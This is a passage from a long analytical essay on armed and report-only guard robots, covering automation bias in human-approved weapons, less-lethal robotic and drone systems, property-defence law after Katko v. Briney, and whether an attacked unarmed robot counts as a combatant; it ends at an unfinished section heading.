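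The Defense Science Board blamed poor electronic identification, weak links between air defence systems, and a "largely automatic" operating protocol. The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory agreed, and Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the team also urged the Army to reconsider how expert the crews needed to be.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, went further and barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one. The same rule would hamper a sentry watching people on foot far less.

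### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how US forces decide what to attack, without announcing the change. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV disclosed it in June. A new chapter describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

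Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the statement does not specify which decisions are critical. Phalanx also already evaluates and engages targets by itself, so the claim about AI is true only if Phalanx does not count as AI.

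The word "initiates" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the AI proposes a strike and waits for approval, which keeps a human in the loop, but "monitoring" suggests that the AI goes ahead unless someone objects. The document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use, but these cautions do not settle what happens when the person monitoring the AI says nothing.

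The doctrine concerns military targeting in general, not guard robots, but its argument from speed should be tested the same way. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Outdated data was the likely cause. The school was one of 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Separate teams may have had much longer for each target, but the hurry came from the number of strikes the military had planned. A building does not move, so an attacker can take as long as it chooses to check the target.

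Extra time to check intelligence can prevent a disaster. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, citing CNN, reports that a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials rechecked the intelligence report and found the mistake. If the system had begun the operation on its own, with a human monitoring it, someone would have had to find the error while the operation was running.

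The Pentagon is investing in more autonomy. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic systems across the military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

### How approval drifts into supervision

A human-in-the-loop weapon can become a human-on-the-loop weapon in practice without any change to its software. Suppose an armed sentry in a war zone sends its operator 100 requests to fire each month, and 99 of them are correct. At first the operator studies each picture for a minute. After several weeks without a mistake, she approves each request in two seconds, and the gun now fires unless something unusual makes her stop. On average, one wrongful shooting a month gets through, the same number as if the gun didn't need her approval.

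A more accurate machine makes this habit more likely. A guard who gets frequent false alarms learns to dismiss requests, but an operator whose machine is nearly always right learns to approve them and gets less and less practice at spotting its mistakes. The habit can also form with a less accurate machine. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified bombing targets in Gaza, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

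If alarms increase and the operator falls behind, her employer may let her approve several targets with one click, or give standing approval for a stretch of fence at night. The employer might then add a timer that treats an unanswered request as approval. Each change saves time and may look minor to whoever makes it, but the timer makes the design human on the loop, even if the manual still describes it as human in the loop.

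Operators' skills can fade in the meantime. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Major General Michael Vane, the commander who asked for the human-factors study of the shootings, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. In his experience, officials considered the requirement for "positive human control" met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

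A UK parliamentary committee raised the same problem in a report on automated decisions in general, saying that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*).

An owner can use the log to check whether the operator is still assessing the pictures. If the average approval time falls from a minute to two seconds while the pictures are no clearer, the operator has probably stopped. Training helps to some extent. Hawley reports that the Army now teaches Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, but mistakes like those of 2003 still occur in software tests, particularly when events depart from the script.

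The owner can also limit how many requests the sentry may send an operator in an hour and keep the gun from firing at any further targets once it reaches that limit. The operator then still makes a real decision about each shot, but during a large attack some intruders will get through. If the owner cannot accept that, a supervised mode with a narrow target description and a short time limit is safer than an approval button that the operator presses out of habit.

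## Whether a guard robot should only report or also subdue

The guns described so far are lethal, so a mistaken approval can kill someone. Some designers have tried to reduce the harm from mistakes by giving robots less-lethal weapons, such as pepper spray, stun devices and sponge-tipped bullets. These are meant to stop or repel a person without killing, though they can still injure and occasionally do kill. If the depot robot sprayed the mechanic by mistake, he would probably recover, so its owner might let it act sooner and with less checking. The owner could also leave the robot unarmed and have it call somebody.

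### What each response requires someone to judge

A robot that finds a person somewhere they aren't allowed can do several things short of hurting them. The table lists these in order of force.

| Response | What somebody has to judge first | Result if the person is the mechanic |
|---|---|---|
| Silent alert | Whether the detection is worth a guard's time | The guard loses a few minutes |
| Spoken warning | Whether it is a person, and whether he should know that the robot has found him | He is startled, but he can answer |
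| Lights and sirens | Whether he understood the warning and ignored it | He may panic, as may anyone nearby |
| Blocking the way | Where he is going, and whether he can still leave | He may trip, collide with the robot or feel trapped |
| Less-lethal force | Whether he is dangerous enough to justify hurting him, and who else is in range | He is injured |

Sensors can help a good deal with the first two judgements, which are mostly about whether somebody is there. The later ones depend on what the person has understood and what he intends. A camera can show that he kept walking after the warning, but not whether he is a thief ignoring it or a man who didn't hear it because he was wearing ear defenders.

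The middle responses can also injure people. The US Navy's ROBART III had three sirens of 103 decibels each, and the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends no more than about seven and a half minutes of exposure a day at that level. Strobe lights can set off seizures in some people with epilepsy. A heavy robot that moves to block someone's way can hurt them, and so can one on ordinary patrol. In July 2016 a 300-pound security robot made by the Californian company Knightscope knocked over a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. His parents said it had driven into him, while the company said he had run into it.

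### ROBART III's compressed-air gun

ROBART III reached the top of this list. Ciccimaro and colleagues describe its six-barrelled gun, which could fire all its barrels in about a second and a half. Its ammunition included plastic bullets, steel ball bearings, and sharpened spring-steel darts that stood in for tranquilliser darts. They call the gun non-lethal, but a steel dart could blind someone. Real tranquilliser would add another difficulty, because a safe dose depends on a person's weight and health, which a robot can at best guess from a picture.

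The operator chose between two modes before the gun began to track anyone. In manual mode she watched the video, put a red laser spot on the target and decided whether to fire. She could also make the robot's base turn with the gun and set a forward speed, so that the robot chased the person she aimed at.

In automatic mode, the robot decided whether to fire. It fired once it had stayed locked on the same target for a set time and its other sensors had confirmed an intruder. *An Advanced Telereflexive Tactical Response Robot* (Everett, Gilbreath and Ciccimaro, 2001) adds that the operator had to authorise fire beforehand.

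The two conditions the robot checked for itself are sensible tests of whether a person is really there, but not of whether he is dangerous. The mechanic would meet both by walking slowly across the room. The operator's authorisation helps only if she gives it after seeing him. If she gives it when the robot enters the building, she has approved shooting whoever turns up, and the robot no longer has a human in the loop.

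ROBART III remained a laboratory prototype for developing the controls. It shows that engineers could automate a less-lethal shot in the 1990s, but it provides no evidence on whether the gun would have stopped a burglar or how often it would have hit someone else.

### Putting the weapon on a second vehicle

The US Air Force tried another arrangement in the early 2000s, in a demonstration called REDCAR (Remote Detection, Challenge and Response). One of the outdoor MDARS robots patrolled, while a smaller and faster vehicle, the SCOUT, carried equipment for challenging intruders and both lethal and less-lethal weapons. The patrol robot could also carry a third, much smaller robot to look into cramped places.

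StrategyPage (2004), a military news site, describes what seems to be the same effort from the controller's side. The controller could oversee several robots at once, as with MDARS. When a robot met a suspected intruder, she could play one of dozens of translated phrases, such as an order to drop a weapon. If the intruder did not back off, she could use a remotely controlled rifle or machine gun, or something like a pepper spray dispenser. The site puts the cost of converting an all-terrain vehicle for patrol at about $200,000.

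If the weapon is on a separate vehicle, a false alarm from the patrol robot can at worst summon that vehicle. If the armed vehicle waits 600 metres away and drives at ten metres per second, the controller has a minute to study the picture and talk to the suspected intruder. The armed vehicle also provides a second camera angle when it arrives. Meanwhile, the patrol robot can work among staff all day without pointing a weapon at them. But the owner has to pay for two vehicles, and a minute may be too long to wait if the intruder is already attacking someone.

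The SCOUT also put a lethal and a less-lethal weapon under the same controls, and people in a hurry can confuse the two. In 2021 a police officer in Minnesota shot and killed a driver, Daunte Wright, after mistaking her pistol for her stun gun. Arming the vehicle only with pepper spray would rule out that error. REDCAR was a concept demonstration, so it could show that the vehicles worked together, but not how guards would use the weapons after months of false alarms from animals.

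### Turrets over a refugee camp

Israel has used remote-controlled less-lethal weapons on people. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank" (2022) describes two turrets on a guard tower above Al Arub, a crowded Palestinian refugee camp, and others in nearby Hebron. The turrets can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Soldiers inside a guard tower choose the targets and press a button to fire.

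Michal Mor, chief executive of Smart Shooter, which built the Al Arub turrets, said that the system always has "a man in the loop" who decides on the target. The soldier also chooses the ammunition and can lock the turret onto one part of a person's body. The gun fires only after software has calculated the effects of wind, distance and speed, so the machine helps determine exactly when it fires. Because a bystander could step in front of the target before then, the soldier needs to be able to cancel the shot.

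The army expected the turrets to reduce harm because they keep soldiers away from the violence and their better aim lets them hit less sensitive parts of the body and avoid bystanders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that automated systems could reduce violence because they aim better and have no emotions.

The argument about aim works for sponge-tipped bullets but not for tear gas, which drifts. Residents said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas, and a shopkeeper described keeping doors and windows shut. The argument about distance also looks weaker in practice. Kamel abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, described almost nightly clashes in which soldiers stormed the camp while the turret fired gas up and down the hill. If that is typical, the turret supplemented the soldiers rather than replacing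 them.

Residents also said the machines fired without warning. If so, the soldiers gave people in a residential area no chance to leave before firing. Dror Sadot of B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, pointed out that sponge bullets can cause extreme pain and even kill. The army said in 2022 that it was still testing the system. Without a count of injuries before and after the turrets arrived, nobody outside the army can tell whether they reduced harm.

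### Axon's stun drone

In 2021 Axon, the company that makes the Taser, told its ethics board that it planned to develop a Taser for drones and robots. A Taser fires two barbed probes and passes a current between them, which makes the muscles contract. It reaches at most 25 feet, so police facing an armed person often use a gun, which works from further away. A drone could carry the Taser close to the person while the officer stayed back.

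*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by former members of the board, describes a year of discussion in which the board considered only a small trial. Police would use the drone where getting close to someone would endanger an officer. From the start, some members thought the drone unsuitable for crowd control and border patrol. The board's conditions for the trial required a person to decide on each shot and ruled out standing instructions, such as firing at everyone who held a gun. The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that the shot followed the rules. The operator would be at the scene and would keep both the drone and the suspect in sight unless that was too dangerous.

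Even with those conditions, the board voted eight to four against the trial. The four in favour thought the drone could save many lives in a country where police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year. Most of the majority's objections concerned the police more than the drone, so more accurate aim would not have resolved them. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, many of them do not enforce their own policies, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another.

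Less than three weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced Taser drones for schools. The board had never assessed that use. According to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*, a drone would launch automatically when a microphone with AI software detected gunfire. A remote pilot would then fly it and decide whether to fire the Taser. Fortune (2022) reports that the drone could ram the attacker if the Taser did not work.

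Nine of the board's 12 members resigned. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) objected to the constant camera surveillance that the plan required and said the drone had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. Friedman and colleagues add that such attackers often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and that a drone cannot get through a closed door. Police Magazine reported that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the programme and called the school drone "an idea, not a product". The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

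### Pepper gel in school corridors

Four years later, in the autumn of 2026, Deltona High School in Florida began using drones based on a similar idea from another company, Mithril Defense of Texas. A teacher raises the alarm with an app or a panic button and pilots in Austin fly the drones, so they are not quite robotic sentries, but they show what happens when somebody puts less-lethal force in a building before an attack. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* reports that the company aims to launch within five seconds, reach an attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60.

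According to Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), the drones' pilots would try to talk a student with a gun into putting it down. If he were already shooting, they would immediately use pepper gel or fly a drone into him. A two-pound drone at 60 miles per hour carries nearly three times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90, so a hit on the head could be very serious.

Justin Marston, the chief executive, said the company would ask local police for permission to use force but would not wait for it in an emergency. Since the drones are meant for emergencies, the decision will usually fall to a pilot employed by the company. Jacobs notes in *Florida school to deploy security drones designed to stop school shooters mid-attack* that some of these pilots are as young as 18. A human remains in the loop, but works from another state and has to judge a frightened crowd through a moving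 camera.

Nobody has yet used the drones in a real shooting. The Spokesman-Review's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* reports that Florida will review the number of violent incidents at its three trial schools, measure response times and ask people whether they feel safer. Those measures will not show whether the drones stop gunmen. Geo News cites a database that counted 233 incidents involving firearms at American schools in 2025. At that rate, across roughly 100,000 public schools, the three trial schools together would have about one incident every 140 years. The state could learn more by running unannounced drills with false alarms, armed police officers and fleeing students, and counting how often the pilots choose the wrong person.

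### When help comes too late

The first argument for giving a guard robot some force is that it could act sooner than police. Marston told The Spokesman-Review that most of the shooting in a school attack happens in the first 120 seconds. If that is right, police alerted by a robot that only reports may see the attack clearly but arrive too late to stop most of the shooting.

At the depot, a siren may not help much either. A thief who knows the nearest patrol is ten minutes away can keep stealing for eight minutes and then leave. A live voice that describes his jacket would probably worry him more than a recording, because it proves somebody is watching, but a determined thief might ignore that too.

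The harm an intruder can do before guards arrive matters more than how long they take. In the school, people may die in that time, while the depot's owner loses tools that insurance can replace and the robot's video may help to recover. A long wait for guards is therefore a good reason to let the robot use force where an intruder is likely to attack people, but a poor one where he is likely to steal. Owners can also shorten the wait by moving the patrol closer, or put a better lock on the shed, and neither can injure the mechanic.

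### Does a safe operator use less force?

A guard alone with an intruder in the dark may shoot because he is afraid of dying. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it never has to shoot before establishing whether someone is a threat. It can move closer to check, even if it might be shot. In a 2012 chapter on responsibility for military robots, the Dutch philosophers Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that if a robot can take such risks when a soldier cannot, its designers should consider having it disable or capture people where a soldier might have to kill them.

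Marston makes the same point about his drones in CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*, calling each one "a lump of plastic" that his company can accept losing, unlike an officer. An operator who is not afraid can hold back for another ten seconds while the man at the shed explains himself.

But the operator's safety can also make her more willing to use force. A guard who might be hurt in a struggle has a strong reason to avoid one, and an operator at a desk lacks that reason. Jacobs quotes Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, as telling the Wall Street Journal that force that is easy, remote and free of risk is "going to be overused". Friedman and colleagues add that operators may come to see people as figures on a screen and that, when several people share a decision, each may feel less responsible for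 it.

Research on ordinary Tasers gives some idea of which effect is stronger. Friedman and colleagues summarise three studies that tried to measure the causal effect of carrying them. In Chicago, overall use of force rose 10% after officers received Tasers, without a matching fall in gun use, though incidents decreased after Axon changed its training materials. In Britain, shifts that included officers with Tasers used force 23% more often, but more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first. In Las Vegas, officers used the Taser in place of stronger force, but only in a training exercise where they were in no danger.

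The two field studies fit Stanley's worry better than Arkin's hope, but they do not settle the matter, because an officer with a Taser, unlike a robot's operator, has to stand close to the suspect. The change in Chicago after retraining also suggests that rules and habits matter a good deal. At the least, the results make it unsafe to assume that a less-lethal weapon will replace a lethal one. It can do so only where someone would otherwise have fired a gun, so at a depot whose guards are unarmed, pepper spray on a robot just adds a weapon.

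An owner who wants the benefit of a fearless operator should therefore change the rule for using force along with the equipment. American courts judge police force partly by the danger the officer reasonably perceived. That danger is gone if no officer is there, and Friedman and colleagues suggest agencies may have to reassess their policies. A strict rule would let an operator spray someone only to protect another person at the scene, never to protect the robot or herself. Arkin's argument seems to require such a rule, since a robot that uses force to defend itself loses the advantage he claims for it.

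### Who would get hurt

About 98% of the depot robot's alarms are false, so a robot that sprayed at every alarm would be intolerable. But foxes and branches cause many of the false alarms, and a spoken warning should resolve many of the alarms caused by people. Suppose staff cause 20 of the 100 false alarms each month, 18 of those 20 identify themselves when the robot speaks to them, and half of the intruders run away.

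That leaves two members of staff and about one intruder who have ignored the warning. The warning has cut the number of staff at risk from 20 to two, but a robot that sprayed everyone who stayed silent would still hurt about two members of staff for every intruder. A guard could clear up most of these cases by telephoning the night foreman.

Different assumptions would change these figures. At a locked site with no night shift, for example, almost everyone who stayed might be an intruder. A school under attack is a harder case because many people there run, hide or carry guns for good reasons. Curtis Lavarello, who leads a school security consultancy, told The Spokesman-Review that a pilot might target a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman, especially if a teacher had raised a false alarm. Marston has acknowledged that bystanders could be hurt.

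Friedman and colleagues report that most people shocked with a Taser suffer minor injuries or none, while some break bones or hurt their heads, and a few die. The rare bad outcome is harder to deal with when a robot has used the force, because nobody is standing beside the person. An officer who has used pepper spray can rinse the man's eyes and notice that he is struggling to breathe. Letting a robot use force is more attractive when human help is far away, but the delay also makes any injury more dangerous. If the depot robot sprays a man with asthma and the patrol is ten minutes away, he has to cope alone until it comes.

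### The shotgun behind the bedroom door

Courts dealt with automatic guards long before robots. In 1967, after break-ins at an unoccupied farmhouse they owned in Iowa, Edward and Bertha Briney rigged a shotgun inside to fire when someone opened a bedroom door. Marvin Katko came in looking for old bottles and jars, opened the door and was badly wounded in the leg. Although Katko admitted theft, a jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971).

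Under the rule the court applied, an owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure merely to protect property. He also may not use a device to do what he could not lawfully do in person. The rule has an exception for intruders who threaten someone's life, but nobody was living in the farmhouse.

The Brineys' gun would have shot a firefighter or a lost child as readily as a thief. A supervised robot avoids that objection because its operator can look at the person, talk to him and decide not to fire. But even if the Brineys had been in the bedroom and recognised Katko, they could not lawfully have shot him to protect some jars. The same limit applies to an owner with a robot, however good its camera is.

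The exception is also narrower for a remote operator. A householder who meets a burglar on the stairs may fear for his life, but a guard in a control room half a mile away can rarely claim to fear for hers. Unless someone at the scene is in danger, she is defending property, and the law generally allows only moderate force for that.

Automatic fire makes the robot much more like the spring gun in the Brineys' farmhouse. ROBART III's operator could authorise a shot in advance and let the sensors determine when to fire, which is roughly what the Brineys did with a wire. Better sensors reduce the number of people shot by mistake, but the operator still makes the decision in advance. A warning sign on the fence would probably not protect the owner from liability if the weapon could cause serious injury.

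The comparison with the spring gun in *Katko v. Briney* is weakest for mild force. American law has long tolerated barbed wire and guard dogs within limits, and a court might well treat a short burst of pepper gel more like those than like a shotgun. Steel darts or a drone flown at someone's head would be harder to defend. *Katko* is a civil case from one American state, and police officers and soldiers work under other rules. For a private owner, though, it is a fair warning that owning a robot gives no right to use more force than a guard could.

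### Adding a weapon after the purchase

A robot chosen only to report can still be turned into a weapon later. In July 2016, during a standoff with a gunman who had shot dead five officers, Dallas police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill him. Many people thought the decision was justified, but it shows how easily a desperate commander can arm an unarmed robot.

MDARS changed more gradually. Its engineers had foreseen weapons, and once the patrol vehicle worked, the Air Force could add an armed partner. The West Bank turrets may change too, since Smart Shooter's business is making small arms more accurate. Scharre warned that, without international norms, such systems would eventually carry lethal weapons.

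The Federation of American Scientists' policy proposal *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* would address this risk by regulating what robots do after an agency has bought them. It notes that while the border agency was testing one company's robot dogs, the company was working with another firm to mount weapons on them. Many manufacturers forbid customers to harm people with their robots but cannot enforce the ban.

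The proposal would treat any force from a border robot as unreasonable, even if an officer was steering it. The robot could not spray, strike, detain or threaten anyone, and it would have to stay at least two feet from people, so it could not block their way either. It could still connect them to an officer by voice or video and deliver water and medical supplies. Those supplies matter on the border because 22% of migrant deaths involving an on-duty agent or officer between 2010 and 2021 came from medical distress that began before anyone arrived, according to American Civil Liberties Union figures cited in the proposal. A robot that finds people early could save some of them even if it has no power to detain them.

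Under this strict rule, a robot that came upon one person beating another could only call for help and shout. The drafters seem willing to accept that because a border robot will mostly meet civilians, and because an exception for emergencies would give every agency a reason to fit the weapon in advance. That seems the better choice for a border, but it is harder to accept for a building where people mainly fear an armed attack.

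### What patrol robots do in 2026

Most patrol robots now in ordinary service only watch and report. An April 2026 opinion piece on the American website Observer describes Boston Dynamics robot dogs that patrol data centres in the United States and detect anomalies, while people handle the response. A robot that Dubai's police introduced in October 2025 moves through the crowds at an entertainment complex and sends video to a control centre. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, are testing a robot dog that enters a building first during an armed siege, with officers making every decision about force.

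The piece's conclusion that robots observe and humans decide wherever such systems are deployed is too sweeping, because the robots' software already decides which anomalies people hear about, and the Israeli turrets do more than observe. Still, the examples suggest that owners find a report-only robot worth paying for. A data centre has good locks and guards on site, so it gains little from a robot that can spray someone, and it would be responsible for every technician the robot hurt.

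The same piece proposes that armed police robots should have to perform several times better than human officers on every important measure, in real conditions rather than in a laboratory. It compares this with self-driving cars, whose makers had to show fewer accidents over the same distance. Such a comparison is hard to make for robots that use force, because cars drive millions of miles in which nothing happens, while situations that justify force are rare, and people often disagree afterwards about whether a particular use was justified.

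Foundation, a company in San Francisco, wants to put humanoid robots on the border between the United States and Mexico. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told Fox News (*Humanoid robots could patrol southern border, CEO pitches*, 2026) that its Phantom robot can cross rough ground and tell people from other obstacles. He also said the company had demonstrated it to the Department of Homeland Security. The department said it had no agreement, pilot or contract with Foundation. The current model doesn't handle weather well, though Pathak promised a waterproof one within months.

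The immediate plan is for a sentry that only reports. "They will detect and then flag and then a human would decide", Pathak said. But ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026), which carries the same interview, reports that Foundation would be willing to arm the robots for border work if the federal government asked. Pathak did not expect them to make enforcement decisions on their own in the near future, which leaves open the possibility of an armed robot that fires when an operator approves.

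eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* (2026) reports that Foundation also holds $24 million in government research contracts to evaluate uses that include weapons handling. That makes a humanoid different from the other robots here. Arming a wheeled patrol robot takes new hardware, which an inspector could find. A robot with hands that can work an ordinary rifle needs only the rifle and suitable software. Checking the robot for weapons would then reveal very little about what it could do the next day, and a buyer who wanted it to remain report-only would have to control the software and the gun cupboard as well.

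## Whether an unarmed robot becomes a combatant when it is attacked

Even if an owner keeps weapons off a robot, other people can still attack it. A thief can smash a report-only sentry with a crowbar, and in a war an enemy soldier can blow it up. According to one argument, such an attack turns even an unarmed robot into a combatant.

### The argument in four steps

Suppose the depot now stores ammunition for an army at war. The robot still patrols the fence, calls the guard and carries no weapon. The argument goes like this:

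1. The robot helps its own side by reporting intruders.
2. The other side therefore has a reason to destroy it.
3. Once someone attacks the robot, it or its owner has to respond.
4. The robot is now part of the fighting. Leaving out the weapons has not kept it out, so it is a combatant.

An unarmed sentry can still help its side. Remotely fired guns are useless if their operators cannot see, which is why Hamas attacked cameras as well as guns when it broke through the Gaza fence in 2023.

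How much the enemy gains by destroying the robot depends on what the control room does when the robot stops signalling. Suppose the robot sends a signal every two seconds, and the computer raises an alarm after three missed signals. A raider who shoots the robot has about six seconds before the guard is alerted, and the patrol then sets out much as if the robot had reported him. He still gains something, because the guard can't see how many raiders there are or which way they went. He gains much more if the radio link fails several times every night, because the guard will have learned to ignore the alarm.

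*Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes how troops in Iraq and Afghanistan sent unarmed robots into buildings and tunnels ahead of them. If somebody attacked the robot, the soldiers outside knew the place was unsafe. The robot had then served its purpose, even if it was destroyed and nobody shot back.

An owner whose robot is attacked does not have to respond with force. He can send soldiers, send a second robot, or accept the loss of the first. The argument that the attack makes the robot a combatant works only if he has no choice. It also treats "part of the fighting", which describes many things in a war, as equivalent to "combatant", which is a defined legal term.

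### Combatants are people

In the law of war, a combatant is a person with the right to take part in hostilities. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives this status to members of the armed forces other than medical staff and chaplains. The enemy may attack a combatant at almost any time, even while he is asleep, but not once he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A state that captures him must treat him as a prisoner of war and may not punish him merely for having fought.

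Combatant status makes no sense for a robot, which cannot surrender and which no court would try for fighting. An army that captures an enemy robot can keep it or take it apart for study, as it can with a captured truck. Fitting the robot with a machine gun would not make it a combatant. The SGR-A1 on the Korean border is a weapon, and it is no more a combatant than a rifle is. The argument therefore puts too much weight on whether the robot is armed and whether anyone attacks it.

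Combatant status does matter for the people who operate the robot. A soldier at the console was already a combatant before the robot was deployed. A civilian contractor doing the same job is not a combatant, but if he passes the positions of enemy troops to soldiers who then fire on them, he may be taking a direct part in hostilities. If so, the enemy may lawfully attack him while he does it.

### When the enemy may lawfully destroy the robot

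The same treaty sets a separate test for objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

The robot at the ammunition depot probably meets both conditions on its first night of patrol. It helps protect ammunition that an army is about to use, and a raiding party would have a better chance without it. The enemy may therefore attack it even if no one has fired at it before, provided the attack would not cause excessive harm to nearby civilians. The test does not require an earlier attack, so being attacked does not change the robot's legal position, except that a wrecked robot may no longer be worth attacking.

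A patrol robot in a shopping centre in the same country is a civilian object, and it remains one if an enemy soldier shoots it. If the army takes over its cameras to watch for enemy troops, the robot may become a military objective through its use. It stops being one when the army hands the cameras back and has no plan to use them again.

*A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a 2006 presentation by Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, quotes Major Craig Burton, a US Air Force lawyer. Burton said that American forces could target either people or things when they were military objectives. In many situations they could aim at a man holding a gun or at the gun, and "legally there's no difference". The outcomes differ greatly, however, because the man may die, or may surrender and have to be fed, while the gun is destroyed.

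Someone who calls the robot a combatant may not be using the word in its legal sense, though. The speaker may only mean that the enemy will treat the robot as an enemy. That is true of a military sentry, but armies destroy bridges for similar reasons, and bridges are not considered combatants. The speaker may instead mean that owners will eventually give the robot defences, or that its loss will draw people into fighting. Those two claims are more interesting because they could be true of a robot with no legal status.

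### What a robot can do under attack

The simplest response for a robot under attack is to keep recording and transmit the images before anyone can destroy them. Canning wanted armed robots to record and download their sensor data around every engagement, in case an enemy tricked one into killing the wrong person. For an unarmed robot, the recording mainly helps the guard decide what to do next, because she can see whether the attacker is a raider with explosives or a drunk with a bottle.

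The robot's next option is to drive away. The MDARS robots in Nevada could travel at up to 20 miles per hour, faster than most people can run. But if a robot leaves whenever somebody throws a stone, a thief can easily drive it off. It would be better for the robot to retreat 50 metres and keep its camera on the shed. A fixed sentry cannot retreat, so it needs another camera that covers it.

The owner can also make the robot harder to destroy. On a slide headed "Protection", Canning warns designers to expect armed robots to draw fire, and lists Kevlar armour, spare components in different parts of the machine and self-repairing materials. Armour makes a robot more dangerous in a place where people work, because a heavier robot does more damage when it runs into someone. It may be better to buy two cheap robots than one armoured one.

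How the robot behaves may affect whether bystanders help it. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on robots, crime and violence, describes an experiment in which people were more inclined to step in when an abused robot did not react than when it reacted emotionally. Participants also found violence less acceptable if the robot shut down afterwards. A designer could build a sentry that does not react emotionally, but one that shut down would stop reporting. The experiment also studied people's reactions to mistreatment, so its findings may not apply to a raider at an ammunition depot, who has presumably already decided to attack.

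The last option is to resist. Locking the wheels so that a thief can't push the robot over a kerb harms nobody. Pushing back or giving him an electric shock is an engagement, and a robot that can do either is no longer report-only. Another study in the review found that people considered it more acceptable for a human to fight back than for a robot.

### Force to protect a machine with nobody aboard

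Most writing on robots and self-defence does not address whether a robot becomes a combatant when it is attacked. Cooney and colleagues define robot self-defence as a robot's use of force to protect a person in its care from immediate physical danger when that person cannot safely retreat. They exclude robots that defend only themselves, because an owner can repair or replace a robot. They screened 198 records and kept 107, none of which dealt directly with their subject, ordinary robots that defend people as a secondary task. There is even less research on guard robots that defend themselves.

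Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, come closer to the argument's third step. They say military robots cost from $100,000 to millions of dollars each, and ask: if a civilian threatens to destroy one, shouldn't it be able to protect "our very expensive taxpayer-funded investment"?

The robot's price is a poor reason to shoot. When American transport officials weigh the costs of safety rules, they value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, firing to save a $200,000 robot does more harm than good once the chance of killing an innocent person passes about 1.5%. The law is stricter than this calculation, because under the rule in *Katko v. Briney*, an owner may not use force likely to kill merely to protect property such as a robot.

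Lin and colleagues give a better reason, which is that an enemy might trap a robot intact and reprogram it. A captured report-only sentry could not shoot its owners, but it might reveal its patrol routes or send the guard false pictures. The owner can deal with much of that by having the robot erase its codes when somebody lifts it or opens its case. Lin and colleagues also warn that an enemy could exploit a switch that shuts a robot down. That could be disastrous for soldiers relying on an armed robot, but shutting down a report-only sentry has about the same effect as shooting it, and in either case the operators would notice that it had stopped reporting.

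In a war, the guards hardly need a right to defend the robot. They may shoot an enemy raider because he is an enemy combatant, whether or not he was aiming at the robot. If a boy from the village throws stones at it, they may not shoot him, however expensive its camera is.

The hard case is an attacker whom nobody can identify. Canning's presentation recommends that an armed robot under fire destroy the source of the fire, on the ground that "hostile intent is already established". A lawyer would be taking a risk by approving that rule without asking where the robot was. A householder who fires at a machine coming through his door at night may think he is shooting at a burglar, and a farmer may fire because the machine frightens him.

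Shay considers the same question for robots that scout buildings and argues against arming them. The robot's camera shows less than a soldier's own eyes would, so the operator is more likely to kill a civilian by mistake. The operator is also usually within a few hundred yards, and may have to watch for danger to himself while judging a picture on a screen. If a guard is similarly close to her robot and the person who shot it then turns towards her, she may defend herself regardless of what happened to the robot.

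### Canning's proposal that machines target weapons

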